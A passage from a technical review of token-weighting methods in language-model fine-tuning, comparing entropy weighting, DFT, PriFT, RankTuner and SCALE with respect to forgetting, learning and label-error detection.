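The other probabilities add up to 1 − *q*. Their squares add up to (1 − *q*)² if a single rival has all of that probability, and to almost nothing if many tokens share it. The gradient's length therefore lies between 1 − *q* and √2 (1 − *q*). For a given label probability, the gradient is at most √2 (about 1.41) times as long when the model is completely confident in one rival as when it is completely uncertain among them. The length never exceeds √2, however improbable the label is, even though the loss has no upper limit.

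| Case | Change to the label's score | Change to the other scores | Length of gradient | Weight | Length after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident disagreement | up 0.95 | one rival down 0.95 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| B: no preference | up 0.95 | 19 rivals down 0.05 each | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| C: confident agreement | up 0.05 | one rival down 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Entropy weighting treats cases A and B far more differently than their gradients would justify. The gradient in case A is only 38% longer than in case B. In both cases, the label's score would have to rise by ln 19, or 2.94, for the label to reach a probability of one half if no other score changed. Yet after weighting, the push in case A is less than a tenth of the push in case B.

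Entropy mainly changes the direction in which training pushes the model. In case B, training takes a little probability from each of 19 answers, none of which the model preferred. In case A, almost all the probability it takes comes from one answer, which the model may have learned through a great deal of earlier training. Suppressing that answer could harm other knowledge that relies on the same weights, which is consistent with the GPT-2 experiments, where contradictions damaged unrelated facts. But this is a different explanation from a large gradient, and Diao and colleagues did not test it separately.

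The calculation covers only the output scores. Gradients then pass back through the rest of the network, so two that are similar in length at the output can have effects of different sizes. The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights, also affects how far each weight moves. Diao and colleagues used AdamW, a version of the common optimizer Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients. A small gradient that keeps the same sign can therefore move a weight about as far as a large one.

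Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, give another, more general reason not to infer forgetting from single steps. They measured how small changes to a model's weights affected the gap between a correct answer and its strongest rival. Their linear approximation predicted the effect of further small changes well, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. Making a 0.6-billion-parameter model forget a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the approximation. They used plain gradient descent in short runs, so the figures don't carry over directly to Diao and colleagues' experiments, which lasted thousands of updates, but a description of the first step is an even weaker guide to runs that long.

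### An independent test in translation

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ways of reducing forgetting, including both of Diao and colleagues' methods. Its main experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million examples of translation between English and either Spanish or Arabic. The general average covers eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following. The last column is the average for three instructions specific to translation: to use a formal or informal tone, to use masculine or feminine forms, and to make the translation shorter or longer.

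| Training method | General average, Spanish run | General average, Arabic run | Translation instructions, Spanish run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Conflict masking | 55.0 | 57.5 | 31.5 |
| Entropy weighting | 57.8 | 60.1 | 31.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.1 | 66.1 | 35.3 |

All four training methods produced equally good Spanish translations, so differences in learning don't explain the differences in forgetting. Conflict masking didn't reduce forgetting, while entropy weighting saved 2.0 of the 11.0 points lost in the Spanish run. Most of that saving came from DROP, a reading test on which the score rose from 36.4 to 46.5. In earlier runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the two methods saved between 0.3 and 1.3 points out of losses of 6.3 to 8.1.

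Elastic weight consolidation did far better. It adds a penalty to the loss,

λ Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ⁰ its value before fine-tuning, *F*ᵢ an estimate of its importance and λ the strength of the penalty. To estimate importance, the researchers ran the original model on 10,000 general instruction examples and averaged the squared gradients for each weight. A large value means that a small change to that weight would noticeably alter the model's answers to such examples. Training can then change unimportant weights freely but has to pay for changing important ones. In the Spanish run, this gave a better score than ordinary fine-tuning on all eight benchmarks.

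Elastic weight consolidation had some advantage in this comparison because it used general examples, which Diao and colleagues' methods do without. When Scholz and colleagues estimated importance from 1,600 examples of the translation instructions instead, the general average was 58.1, only slightly better than entropy weighting. But two methods that needed no extra data also beat entropy weighting. LoRA, which limits changes to a small number of directions, reached 61.3, and a method that selectively pulls weights back towards their original values reached 60.2.

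Conflict masking failed because almost no tokens qualified for it, even though the researchers had widened the cutoffs to the lowest 25% of each ranking. Per batch, an average of 2,773 tokens had low enough entropy and 2,619 had low enough label probability, but only 0.36 met both conditions. If the two properties had been unrelated, about 670 tokens would have met both. With so few tokens masked, the training was nearly identical to ordinary fine-tuning.

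This accident also gives an idea of how much two nearly identical runs can differ. When asked for formal Spanish, the model complied in 50.0% of the scored cases after ordinary fine-tuning and in 11.2% after conflict masking. The masking removed only one token every few batches, so the gap is more likely due to chance. If chance can move one score by almost 40 points, differences of one or two points in the general average deserve little weight.

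The translation instructions also show that general benchmarks can miss the loss of a specific ability. Elastic weight consolidation kept the general average within 1.7 points of the original, but the model lost most of its ability to follow these instructions. Asked for a formal translation of a question about someone's favourite film, it used the informal "tu". The instruction-following score stayed high (67.0) when the researchers added examples of the instructions to the training data, but fell to 33.7 when those examples worded the instructions differently from the test. Diao and colleagues measured three general benchmarks, so they would have missed a similar loss outside them.

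### Why conflicts were common in one dataset and rare in the other

The type of text may explain part of this. A sentence usually has several good translations, so at many points where the label is surprising, the model spreads its probability over several tokens. In a mathematical solution, the next token is nearly fixed for long stretches. If the solution uses different notation or an unexpected name, the model can be both confident and wrong about the next token.

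The cutoffs may matter as much. How confident a model is in the lowest 15% or 25% of an entropy ranking depends on the dataset. Diao and colleagues place their 15% entropy cutoff at about 0.17 on the scale from zero to one, which is 0.51 nats. By the bound given earlier, the top answer at that cutoff may have a probability of only 0.60. In the translation data, about one in 7,700 of the low-entropy tokens was also improbable. If the model was well calibrated, a rate that low implies a typical confidence of around 0.9999. The same rule therefore probably selected moderately confident predictions in Diao and colleagues' data and near-certain ones in the translation data, where a fixed entropy cutoff might have found more conflicts.

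The training also differed. Diao and colleagues made ten passes through the data, so each conflicting example updated the model ten times, and their learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, was ten times higher. Scholz and colleagues made one pass and used a different family of models. Their experiment therefore tests whether the methods transfer to another task and is not a replication.

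Even so, it limits the claim that confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. The model lost 11 points in a run with almost no extreme conflicts. Less extreme conflicts could still have contributed, but entropy weighting has no cutoff, so it would have reduced their influence too. It recovered only 2 points.

### Forgetting without conflicts

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama and Qwen models forgot a great deal even when fine-tuned on their own correct answers to the training questions, written before fine-tuning began. Such answers should contain few confident conflicts, because a model that strongly favours one token seldom writes another. This suggests that conflicts with another author's text are not the main cause of forgetting.

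Forgetting became mild or disappeared when the model wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. Reinforcement learning, which uses new answers at every step, caused the least forgetting. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions with answers from a larger model, its accuracy rose by 11.1 points on those questions but fell by an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it rose by 14.6 points on the questions and didn't fall on the other tasks. Forgetting seems to depend less on who wrote the text than on whether the text still matches the model as the model changes during training.

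This doesn't rule out Diao and colleagues' explanation. A training answer that fit the model's predictions at the start may become one it confidently disagrees with later, and Chen and colleagues did not count tokens where this happened. They also used a learning rate ten times higher than Diao and colleagues did. A lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more training. Still, Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that removing conflicts identified before fine-tuning would not be enough to protect what the model already knows.

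They also suggest why fresh answers help. In a simplified simulation, they represented a model's knowledge as two bell curves, one for old abilities and one for the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning moved probability from the old curve to cover the new target, while training on the model's current output mostly shifted the new curve and left the old one in place. When the model had only one curve, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly less damage than training on current output, so the explanation depends on the model storing old and new abilities somewhat separately.

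### Distance from the original model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) links forgetting to how far fine-tuning moves a model's answers on the new task. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's original probability to its new one, taken over answers drawn from the original model. It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and large if once-common answers have become rare.

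The researchers first studied a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so the task had many equally good solutions. They trained the network further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58%.

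In the most telling test, the researchers computed labels that were correct but stayed as close as possible to the original model's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On this account, reinforcement learning protects what the model knows only because it tends to find a solution close to the original model, while written labels can require a more distant one. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, a weaker but still substantial relationship.

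A confident disagreement clearly requires a large move, but so does any other improbable label. Suppose training raises the label's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 and the other answers shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is then

0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.65 nats,

and this is true in both case A and case B. How the model divided the remaining probability makes no difference. If distance from the original model is what causes forgetting, a label that surprises an uncertain model should do as much harm as one that contradicts a confident model, and a mask should select tokens by label probability alone.

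Scholz and colleagues tested a mask of this kind, which removed the least probable quarter of the tokens. With the smaller model trained on Spanish, the general average was 42.0 with the mask and 37.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. With the larger model, it was 53.0 with the mask and 55.8 without it. Translation quality was lower with the mask in both cases. So this prediction has no consistent support either.

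Penalising the distance directly has also had mixed results. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised Qwen3-4B's general average from 76.5 to 79.6, almost as much as entropy weighting did. But it made no real difference to GLM4-9B, and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly worse with it. In the Spanish translation run, the penalty saved the same 2.0 points as entropy weighting. Scholz and colleagues note that all these methods work on the training inputs and don't directly limit how the model responds to other prompts. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why moving further from the original model on a new task should damage old abilities. Distance may be a good indicator of forgetting in many settings without causing it.

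### Tokens that never appear in the new data

The gradient formula suggests that training can also cause damage when the examples don't conflict with what the model knows. At every position in the text, training lowers the score of every token except the label. Tokens that regularly appear as labels have their scores raised again, but the score of a token that never appears in the new data is only pushed down.

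In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting in their experiments to this effect. Each token has an output embedding, a list of numbers that the model combines with its representation of the context to compute the token's score. For an absent token, the gradient on this embedding is tiny at each step but keeps the same direction, and Adam turns such gradients into nearly full-size updates.

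The researchers trained several models on Korean text while keeping selected groups of weights fixed. Fixing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, with no loss of learning. Fixing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed at most 12%. They then raised epsilon for the output embeddings only. Epsilon is a constant that limits how much Adam enlarges small gradients. Raising it removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

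Masking confident conflicts would leave most of this damage in place, because it builds up at every position, even where the model predicts the label correctly. How much this damage matters depends on the data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions, raising epsilon removed only 6 to 15% of the forgetting, compared with 30 to 43% for Korean instructions. Most fine-tuning on familiar kinds of English text probably does its damage elsewhere in the network.

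The effect might still have contributed to Diao and colleagues' most striking result, Qwen3-4B's loss of 10.7 points on a Chinese-language test. The mathematics problems came from English-language collections, so fine-tuning may have lowered the probability of Chinese tokens that the data never contained. But Qwen2.5-32B trained on the same data, and its score on the Chinese test rose slightly, from 91.9 to 93.8, so missing Chinese tokens can't explain the loss on their own. Repeating the Qwen3-4B run with a higher epsilon in the output layer would take little compute and would test whether they contributed.

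## Should training give these examples less weight, more weight or extra support?

Ordinary fine-tuning counts every token's loss equally. Most proposals for handling confident disagreements change this by multiplying the loss by a weight *w*:

weighted loss = −*w* ln(label probability).

The gradient scales with the weight *w*, so each update raises the label's score in proportion to *w*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the label probability. A weight of 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and a weight of 0 removes the token. Diao and colleagues' entropy weighting gives a weight of about 0.07 in cases A and C and 1 in case B. Other researchers have drawn very different conclusions from the same two quantities, label probability and entropy, including the opposite one, that a confident disagreement deserves extra weight.

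### Weighting by label probability

The simplest rule sets *w* = *q*. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT. Cases A and B get a weight of 0.05 and case C gets 0.95. Each update treats the weight as a constant, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by making the label even less probable.

The argument for the rule comes from reinforcement learning, where training makes an answer more probable in proportion to its reward. Wu and colleagues show that ordinary fine-tuning is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the model receives a reward of 1/*q* for writing the label, where *q* is the label's probability, and nothing otherwise. For a label with a probability of 0.05, the reward is 20. They argue that such large rewards destabilise training and encourage memorisation. Multiplying by *q*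 makes the reward for writing the label 1, whatever the label's probability.

The equivalence is sound, but the danger is less clear. A model that gives the label a probability of 0.05 writes it about once in 20 attempts, so a reward of 20 for writing it averages 1 per attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning computes that average directly instead of sampling the rare large reward, so its gradient on the output scores stays bounded.

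DFT raises the label's score in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.0475 in all three cases, compared with 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 in ordinary fine-tuning. The increase is largest at *q* = 0.5, so DFT concentrates on labels to which the model already gives a probability near 0.5. It doesn't distinguish confident disagreement with the label from a lack of preference.

Wu and colleagues tested DFT on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% on five mathematics tests before training, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% after DFT. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%.

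This large lead does not carry over to all training data. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen model on 46,000 problems with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 48.5% on the paper's mathematics tests and DFT 48.4%, though DFT did better on three tests outside mathematics (53.0% against 51.3%). Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model by 27 points in that experiment, but by only about two on NuminaMath-CoT. DFT's lead on NuminaMath-CoT may therefore be mainly due to how badly ordinary fine-tuning does there. Nearly all the mathematics comparisons of the other weighting rules also use NuminaMath-CoT.

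### Leaving out improbable tokens

A stricter rule, used by a method called ProFit, drops every token whose label probability *q* is below a cutoff. This is the same as masking tokens with high perplexity, since a single token's perplexity is 1/*q*, which is 20 in cases A and B and 1.05 in case C. ProFit's rationale is that many improbable tokens could be replaced by other expressions, and that training on them ties the model to one wording.

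Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, compared ProFit with other methods and found that the results depended on the subject. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DFT averaged 34.7% in mathematics, ProFit 32.7% and ordinary fine-tuning 20.0%. When they trained the same model on programming, ordinary fine-tuning scored highest at 45.7%, followed by ProFit at 44.2% and DFT at 40.0%.

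In one medical experiment, training on improbable tokens worked better than training on probable ones. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical questions, which raised its average on three medical tests from 31.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the more probable half of the tokens gave 27.3%, worse than no training, and training only on the less probable half gave 33.8%. An older general-purpose model has learned little medicine, so a token it rates as improbable may well be the fact the question is meant to teach. Splitting the tokens in half is much cruder than masking a few extreme ones, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that improbable tokens are mostly noise.

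### Taking the weights from the original model

Wang and colleagues' main concern is a feedback loop in DFT. The weights come from the model being trained, so a label that starts with a high probability gets larger updates, which further raise its probability and weight. They tracked tokens from 64 held-out examples. The probabilities of the tokens that started highest soon approached 1, while those that started lowest fell towards zero. Ordinary fine-tuning showed a milder version of the same drift.

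Their method, PriFT, computes the weights once, using a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. One version, PriFT-prob, is DFT with these fixed probabilities. PriFT-prob can overemphasise easy tokens such as function words, so the researchers also designed PriFT-mass. This version drops a label if the tokens ranked above it have more than half of the probability, and gives all other labels full weight.

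PriFT-mass comes closest to targeting only confident disagreement. In case A, it drops the label because the rival has a probability of 0.95. In cases B and C, it keeps the label because nothing ranks above it. Its cutoff also doesn't depend on rankings within the dataset, unlike Diao and colleagues' mask, which removed almost nothing from the translation data. But the exact tie in case B makes PriFT-mass look better than it is. If the 20 probabilities differed slightly, it would drop labels in roughly the lower half of the ranking, even though the model had no real preference.

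The table gives the researchers' averages over five mathematics tests. The first figure in each pair is the accuracy of a single attempt, and the second is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.0 / 64.1 | 29.9 / 66.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5 / 55.5 | 23.2 / 55.0 |
| Entropy weighting | 23.1 / 56.8 | 23.6 / 56.1 |
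| DFT | 35.9 / 53.9 | 36.4 / 57.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 / 68.6 | 36.7 / 63.8 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 / 69.6 | 39.2 / 65.6 |

DFT made single attempts more accurate, but both models solved fewer problems in 16 attempts than before training, which suggests that DFT narrowed the range of solutions they tried. PriFT-prob differs from DFT only in where the probabilities come from, so the 14.8-point gap between their 16-attempt scores on the first model is good evidence that the feedback loop matters.

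The example weights have to come from a reference model that hasn't yet trained on the data. Results were substantially worse when the weights came from a copy that had already trained on as few as 2,000 examples. The method needs one extra pass of the original model over the data, which adds about 17% to the computation when training makes two passes.

The fixed reference is a drawback when the original model is wrong, because PriFT-mass then excludes a correct but improbable label for the whole run. DFT would give that label more weight as its probability rises. Wang and colleagues leave for future work those tasks on which the original model gives little support.

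### Giving surprising mistakes more weight

Yu and colleagues' RankTuner treats a mistake at a low-entropy position as the kind most worth correcting. The label's rank, *R*, is the number of guesses needed to reach it when going through the model's possible next tokens from most to least probable. The expected rank is the average number needed if labels were drawn from the model's own distribution. In case A the label has rank 2, but the expected rank is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05, so the label took nearly twice as many guesses as expected.

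In place of the exact expected rank, the algorithm uses a lower bound *s*. With entropy *H* measured in bits (one nat is 1.44 bits),

*s* = 2 − *p*max if *H* is below 2, and *s* = 2^*H*/4 + 1 otherwise.

The weight is then

*S* = (*q* × *s*)^(−*K*), where *K* = 1/[log₂(ξ + 1)]²

and ξ is the larger of *R* and *s*. In case A, *s* is 1.05, ξ is 2 and *K* is 0.40, which gives a weight of 0.0525^(−0.40), or 3.2. In case B, *s* is 6. The algorithm counts all 20 tied tokens when it ranks the label, so ξ is 20, *K* is only 0.05 and the weight is 1.06. Case C gets 1.00. The formula thus triples the weight of a confident disagreement and hardly changes the others. In a summary for non-specialists, Yu and colleagues describe RankTuner in just this way, as strengthening the signal when a model makes a surprising mistake in a clear situation.

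For mathematics, however, they multiply *S* by the label probability, which brings the three weights to 0.16, 0.05 and 0.95. A confident disagreement then counts three times as much as it does in DFT but only a sixth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. They reason that a model with extensive mathematical training already gives high probability to most of what it should learn, so the improbable tokens are largely noise. They use *S* by itself in other fields, where the improbable tokens hold most of the new knowledge.

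Their main results therefore support a gentler DFT, not extra weight for confident disagreements. They trained on 10,000 NuminaMath-CoT problems. With a single attempt per problem, Qwen3-8B averaged 40.7% correct across the five tests with RankTuner, 38.6% with DFT and 25.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.1% without fine-tuning. TALR, which raises *q* to a power that depends on the typical loss in the batch and ignores entropy, reached 39.2%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TALR was marginally ahead of RankTuner (37.5% to 37.3%). Entropy seems to help more when the model gets 16 attempts, since RankTuner then led TALR by about three points with both models.

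OverTone, one of the methods in the comparison, gives more weight to labels the model gets wrong. It mixes each label with the model's own prediction, which by Yu and colleagues' approximation gives full weight to labels that are not the model's first choice and a tenth of that weight to labels that are. Qwen3-8B averaged 16.6% with OverTone, the worst result in the comparison. This is only weak evidence against extra weight, because the approximation is rough.

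Yu and colleagues also tested whether RankTuner would give high weight to noise. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into 100 of 1,000 mathematical solutions, then scored one passage in each solution, either the inserted sentence or an equally long stretch of a clean solution. When they scored by loss or by entropy, 77% of the 100 highest-scoring passages came from corrupted solutions. With RankTuner, 9% did, about what chance would give. But a wrong number in a calculation differs from a stray sentence about exercise, whose words are hard to predict. A model that can add has low entropy after "3012 + 2473 =", so RankTuner's formula would give high weight to the false answer 7143.

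### The weights side by side

IDFT, another rule in Wang and colleagues' comparison, sets the weight to *w* = *q*^*k*, where *k* = e^(loss − entropy). In case A, loss exceeds entropy by 2.80, so *k* is about 16 and the weight is practically zero.

The table's last column estimates how much training overturns the model's preference in case A, relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The calculation assumes that only the label and its rival matter, that their scores move freely in the direction of the gradient, and that training continues until the label reaches a probability of one half.

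| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C | Training needed to overturn case A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy weighting | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 | 6.9 |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 6.4 |
| ProFit, with a cutoff between 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | never |
| IDFT | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.96 | practically never |
| PriFT-prob | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| PriFT-mass | 0 | 1 | 1 | never |
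| RankTuner | 3.2 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| RankTuner for mathematics | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.1 |

DFT and PriFT-prob start with the same weight, but DFT needs only a third as much training because its weight rises with the label's probability. "Never" refers to training on that example alone, since training on related examples can still change the model's answer. The optimizer also affects these figures. AdamW largely cancels any change that affects all token weights equally, so the effect depends on a token's weight relative to those of other tokens.

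The table also helps explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between IDFT and DFT in mathematics (35.5% and 35.9% for single attempts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B), even though IDFT treats cases A and B very differently and DFT treats them the same. Once a rule has cut the weight of improbable labels to a twentieth, removing the confident disagreements among them may not change much.

### Teaching the background first

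Models often can't answer questions from their own training data, a different failure that Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*. They turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and asked the fine-tuned model each question five times. They counted an example as unlearned if fewer than 20% of the answers were right, meaning the model got all five wrong. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples remained unlearned.

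Conflict with the original model was the smallest of the five identified causes, at 13.2% of failures. Missing background knowledge accounted for 18.7%, forgetting of examples seen earlier in training for 17.4%, too little training for 14.6% and contradictions within the dataset for 14.1%. The remaining 22% of failures have no assigned cause. If the shares hold for all unlearned examples, conflicts with the original model account for failures on about 2% of the training data.

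To find these conflicts before fine-tuning, the researchers flag each example where the original model gives a wrong option a probability above a set threshold. They leave the examples' weights unchanged and collect texts on the topic from Wikipedia and specialist sources. They mix these with general text, continue the model's pretraining on the mixture and only then fine-tune it.

The extra pretraining improved accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points in all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on science questions rose from 68.1 to 70.9%, and its share of confident disagreements fell from 12.3 to 8.8%. In every combination, at least 70% of the disagreements remained after the extra pretraining.

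The design doesn't show that conflicts caused the failures. Reading twenty articles about a topic might help with any question about it, whether or not the model held a false belief before. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have given another copy of the model the same amount of text on topics where it had agreed with the labels. They ran a useful control for missing knowledge, in which ten passes through the medical data instead of two raised the share of learned examples only from 65.3% to 66.8%, while background texts raised it to 82.1%. They report no such control for conflicts. Their estimate of 13.2% is also based on how far the model's probabilities moved during fine-tuning, which is a different criterion from the flag. A large movement doesn't show that the model was confidently wrong beforehand.

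In a further analysis, Xue and colleagues measured contradiction without relying on the model's confidence. They searched the public pretraining text of OLMo2, an open model, for passages related to 35,000 fine-tuning items and had a GPT model compare the two. They found no corresponding knowledge for 19.3% of the items and a conflict for 14.5%. This method separates new facts from contradictory ones more directly than loss or entropy can, but it depends on the search and on GPT's judgement, and few developers have access to their model's pretraining text.

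The extra support can also reduce a model's general performance. After the additional pretraining, OLMo2's scores fell by 1.2 to 8.1% on all six general benchmarks, with the largest drop on a multilingual test. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model was still adjusting to the new information, but they didn't test whether the losses were temporary.

### Reversing what fine-tuning has taught

Li and colleagues point out that all the weights in the table can shrink or enlarge the push towards a label but can't reverse it, because none is negative. If an example teaches the model something harmful, these rules can at best ignore it. This limit applies to each token on its own, since other examples may push the same parts of the network back.

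Their alternative, SCALE, starts with ordinary fine-tuning using LoRA, which stores what the model learns separately from its original weights. It then freezes both and trains small "gates" that control how strongly each learned change acts:

output = original output + λ × learned change.

A gate λ of 1 keeps the change, 0 removes it, −1 reverses it and 2 doubles it. Training sets the gates without labels, by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions.

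Whether lower entropy means better answers depends on which answer is ahead, and Li and colleagues show this with a model that has two answers, one correct. Let *p* be the probability of the correct answer and *m* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] its lead over the other, which is positive when *p* is above one half. Each learned change *i* adds λᵢ*a*ᵢ to the lead, where *a*ᵢ is positive if the change favours the correct answer. The derivative of entropy with respect to *p* is −*m*, and that of *p* with respect to λᵢ is *p*(1 − *p*)*a*ᵢ. Multiplying them gives

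d*H*/dλᵢ = −*m* *p*(1 − *p*) *a*ᵢ.

For a helpful change with *a* = 1, the derivative is −0.18 when *p* is 0.7. Opening the gate therefore lowers entropy, and SCALE strengthens the change. When *p* is 0.3, the derivative is +0.18, so SCALE weakens the helpful change and the correct answer becomes even less probable.

SCALE therefore makes the model more confident in whichever answer is most probable when fine-tuning ends. If the model started with a false belief and fine-tuning raised the correct label's probability only from 0.05 to 0.3, minimising entropy would undo some of that progress. If the model has memorised a false label, SCALE would entrench it. When there are many possible answers, Li and colleagues' proof of improvement depends on the assumption that lower entropy generally comes with better answers.

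The assumption seems to suit models that are already good at the task. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCALE averaged 43.6% in mathematics, compared with 37.5% for DFT and 21.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. These figures overstate SCALE's advantage, because the researchers tried 42 ranges for the gates and reported the one that did best on the test questions. Still, gates limited to values between 0 and 1, which could only weaken a change, beat ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics, and allowing negative values helped all three models further. In programming, the best ranges allowed little or no reversal and a lot of amplification.

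### Matching the rule to the aim

The best evidence favours using weights from the original model to keep old abilities. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems, and its score on HumanEval+, a set of tasks it already did well on, fell from 82.9 to 68.3%. Entropy weighting also gave 68.3%, and DFT gave 60.4%. With PriFT-mass, the score fell only to 78.7%. PriFT-mass also raised the score on the newer problems of LiveCodeBench from 30.5 to 39.9%, so protecting old abilities didn't prevent learning. But PriFT has not been compared with elastic weight consolidation, which protected general abilities far better than entropy weighting did in Scholz and colleagues' translation test.

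When a model is learning a new task, the choice depends on how much it already knows about the field. In mathematics, where the Qwen models were trained heavily, reducing the weight of improbable labels helped in almost every comparison. In the medical experiment, the model learned the most from the improbable tokens, and in programming, DFT often did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Developers whose model is weak in a field should therefore be reluctant to discard training data that the model rates as improbable.

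To change a model's false belief, training has to make the label more likely than an answer the model strongly prefers. Every rule that shrinks the weight in case A delays or prevents this, so ordinary fine-tuning or RankTuner's undiminished formula makes more sense, perhaps with background texts if some loss of general ability is acceptable. The argument for extra weight is mostly arithmetic, though, because the main weighting experiments measured test scores, not whether particular beliefs had changed. Extra weight also makes the model learn wrong labels faster, so it is safe only if someone has checked the labels of the examples that receive it.

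## How often does a confident disagreement reveal a wrong label?

Checking labels by hand is slow, so anyone correcting a large dataset needs to know where to look first. Confident disagreements are an obvious place to start. Precision and recall measure how well this search works. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the search flags. If a dataset has many wrong labels, a search that flags only one glaring error has perfect precision but very low recall.

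### The odds that the label is wrong

Take a task with two possible answers. A share *e* of the labels is wrong, the model is right with probability *c*, and its mistakes are independent of the labeller's. The model and the label then disagree in just two situations. Either the label is wrong and the model is right, which has probability *ec*, or the label is right and the model is wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*). If both are wrong, they agree. The chance that the label is wrong, given a disagreement, is therefore

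*ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)).

| Share of wrong labels (*e*) | Model's accuracy (*c*) | Chance that a disputed label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 22% |
| 3% | 95% | 37% |
| 3% | 99% | 75% |
| 12% | 95% | 72% |

A confident disagreement has exactly a one-half chance of revealing a wrong label when the model's error rate equals that of the labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the model has to be wrong less than 3% of the time for its disagreements to be caused by label errors more often than by its own.

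In the formula, *c* should be the model's actual accuracy on examples where it is that confident. If a model is 99% confident but right only 90% of the time, the chance that the label is wrong is 22%, not 75%.

Under these assumptions, recall is *c*, because the model disagrees with a wrong label whenever its own answer is right. In a dataset of 100,000 examples with 3% wrong labels, a model with 95% accuracy would disagree with 2,850 of the 3,000 wrong labels and 4,850 correct ones, a precision of 37%. With more than two possible answers, the model and the label can be wrong in different ways, but this raises precision to 38% at most.

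Dropping the assumption that the model's errors are independent of the labeller's matters far more. A blurred photograph can mislead both a person and a model, and a model trained on a labeller's mistakes may learn to repeat them. Suppose 12% of labels are wrong, and the model is right on 95% of the correctly labelled examples but only 20% of the wrongly labelled ones. Compared with a model that is right on 95% of both, precision drops from 72% to 35%, and recall from 95% to 20%. Adding more models doesn't help if they make the same mistakes.

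### Confident learning, step by step

The simplest detector flags every label that differs from the model's top prediction. It is less reliable when a model is consistently more confident about some classes than others. Confident learning, a method from Northcutt and colleagues, corrects for this by using a separate confidence threshold for each class.

The first step is to get out-of-sample predictions, usually by cross-validation. Suppose we have done this for ten photographs, five labelled "dog" and five labelled "fox".

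| Label | Label probability of each photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Fox | 0.95, 0.90, 0.75, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 |

The averages become the thresholds. A photograph counts as a probable dog if its dog probability is at least 0.80, and as a probable fox if its fox probability is at least 0.60. With more classes, a photograph may pass several thresholds, and it then counts as the most probable of those classes.

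The third step is to count the photographs by label and by probable class.

| Label | Probable dog | Probable fox | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | 1 | 3 | 1 |

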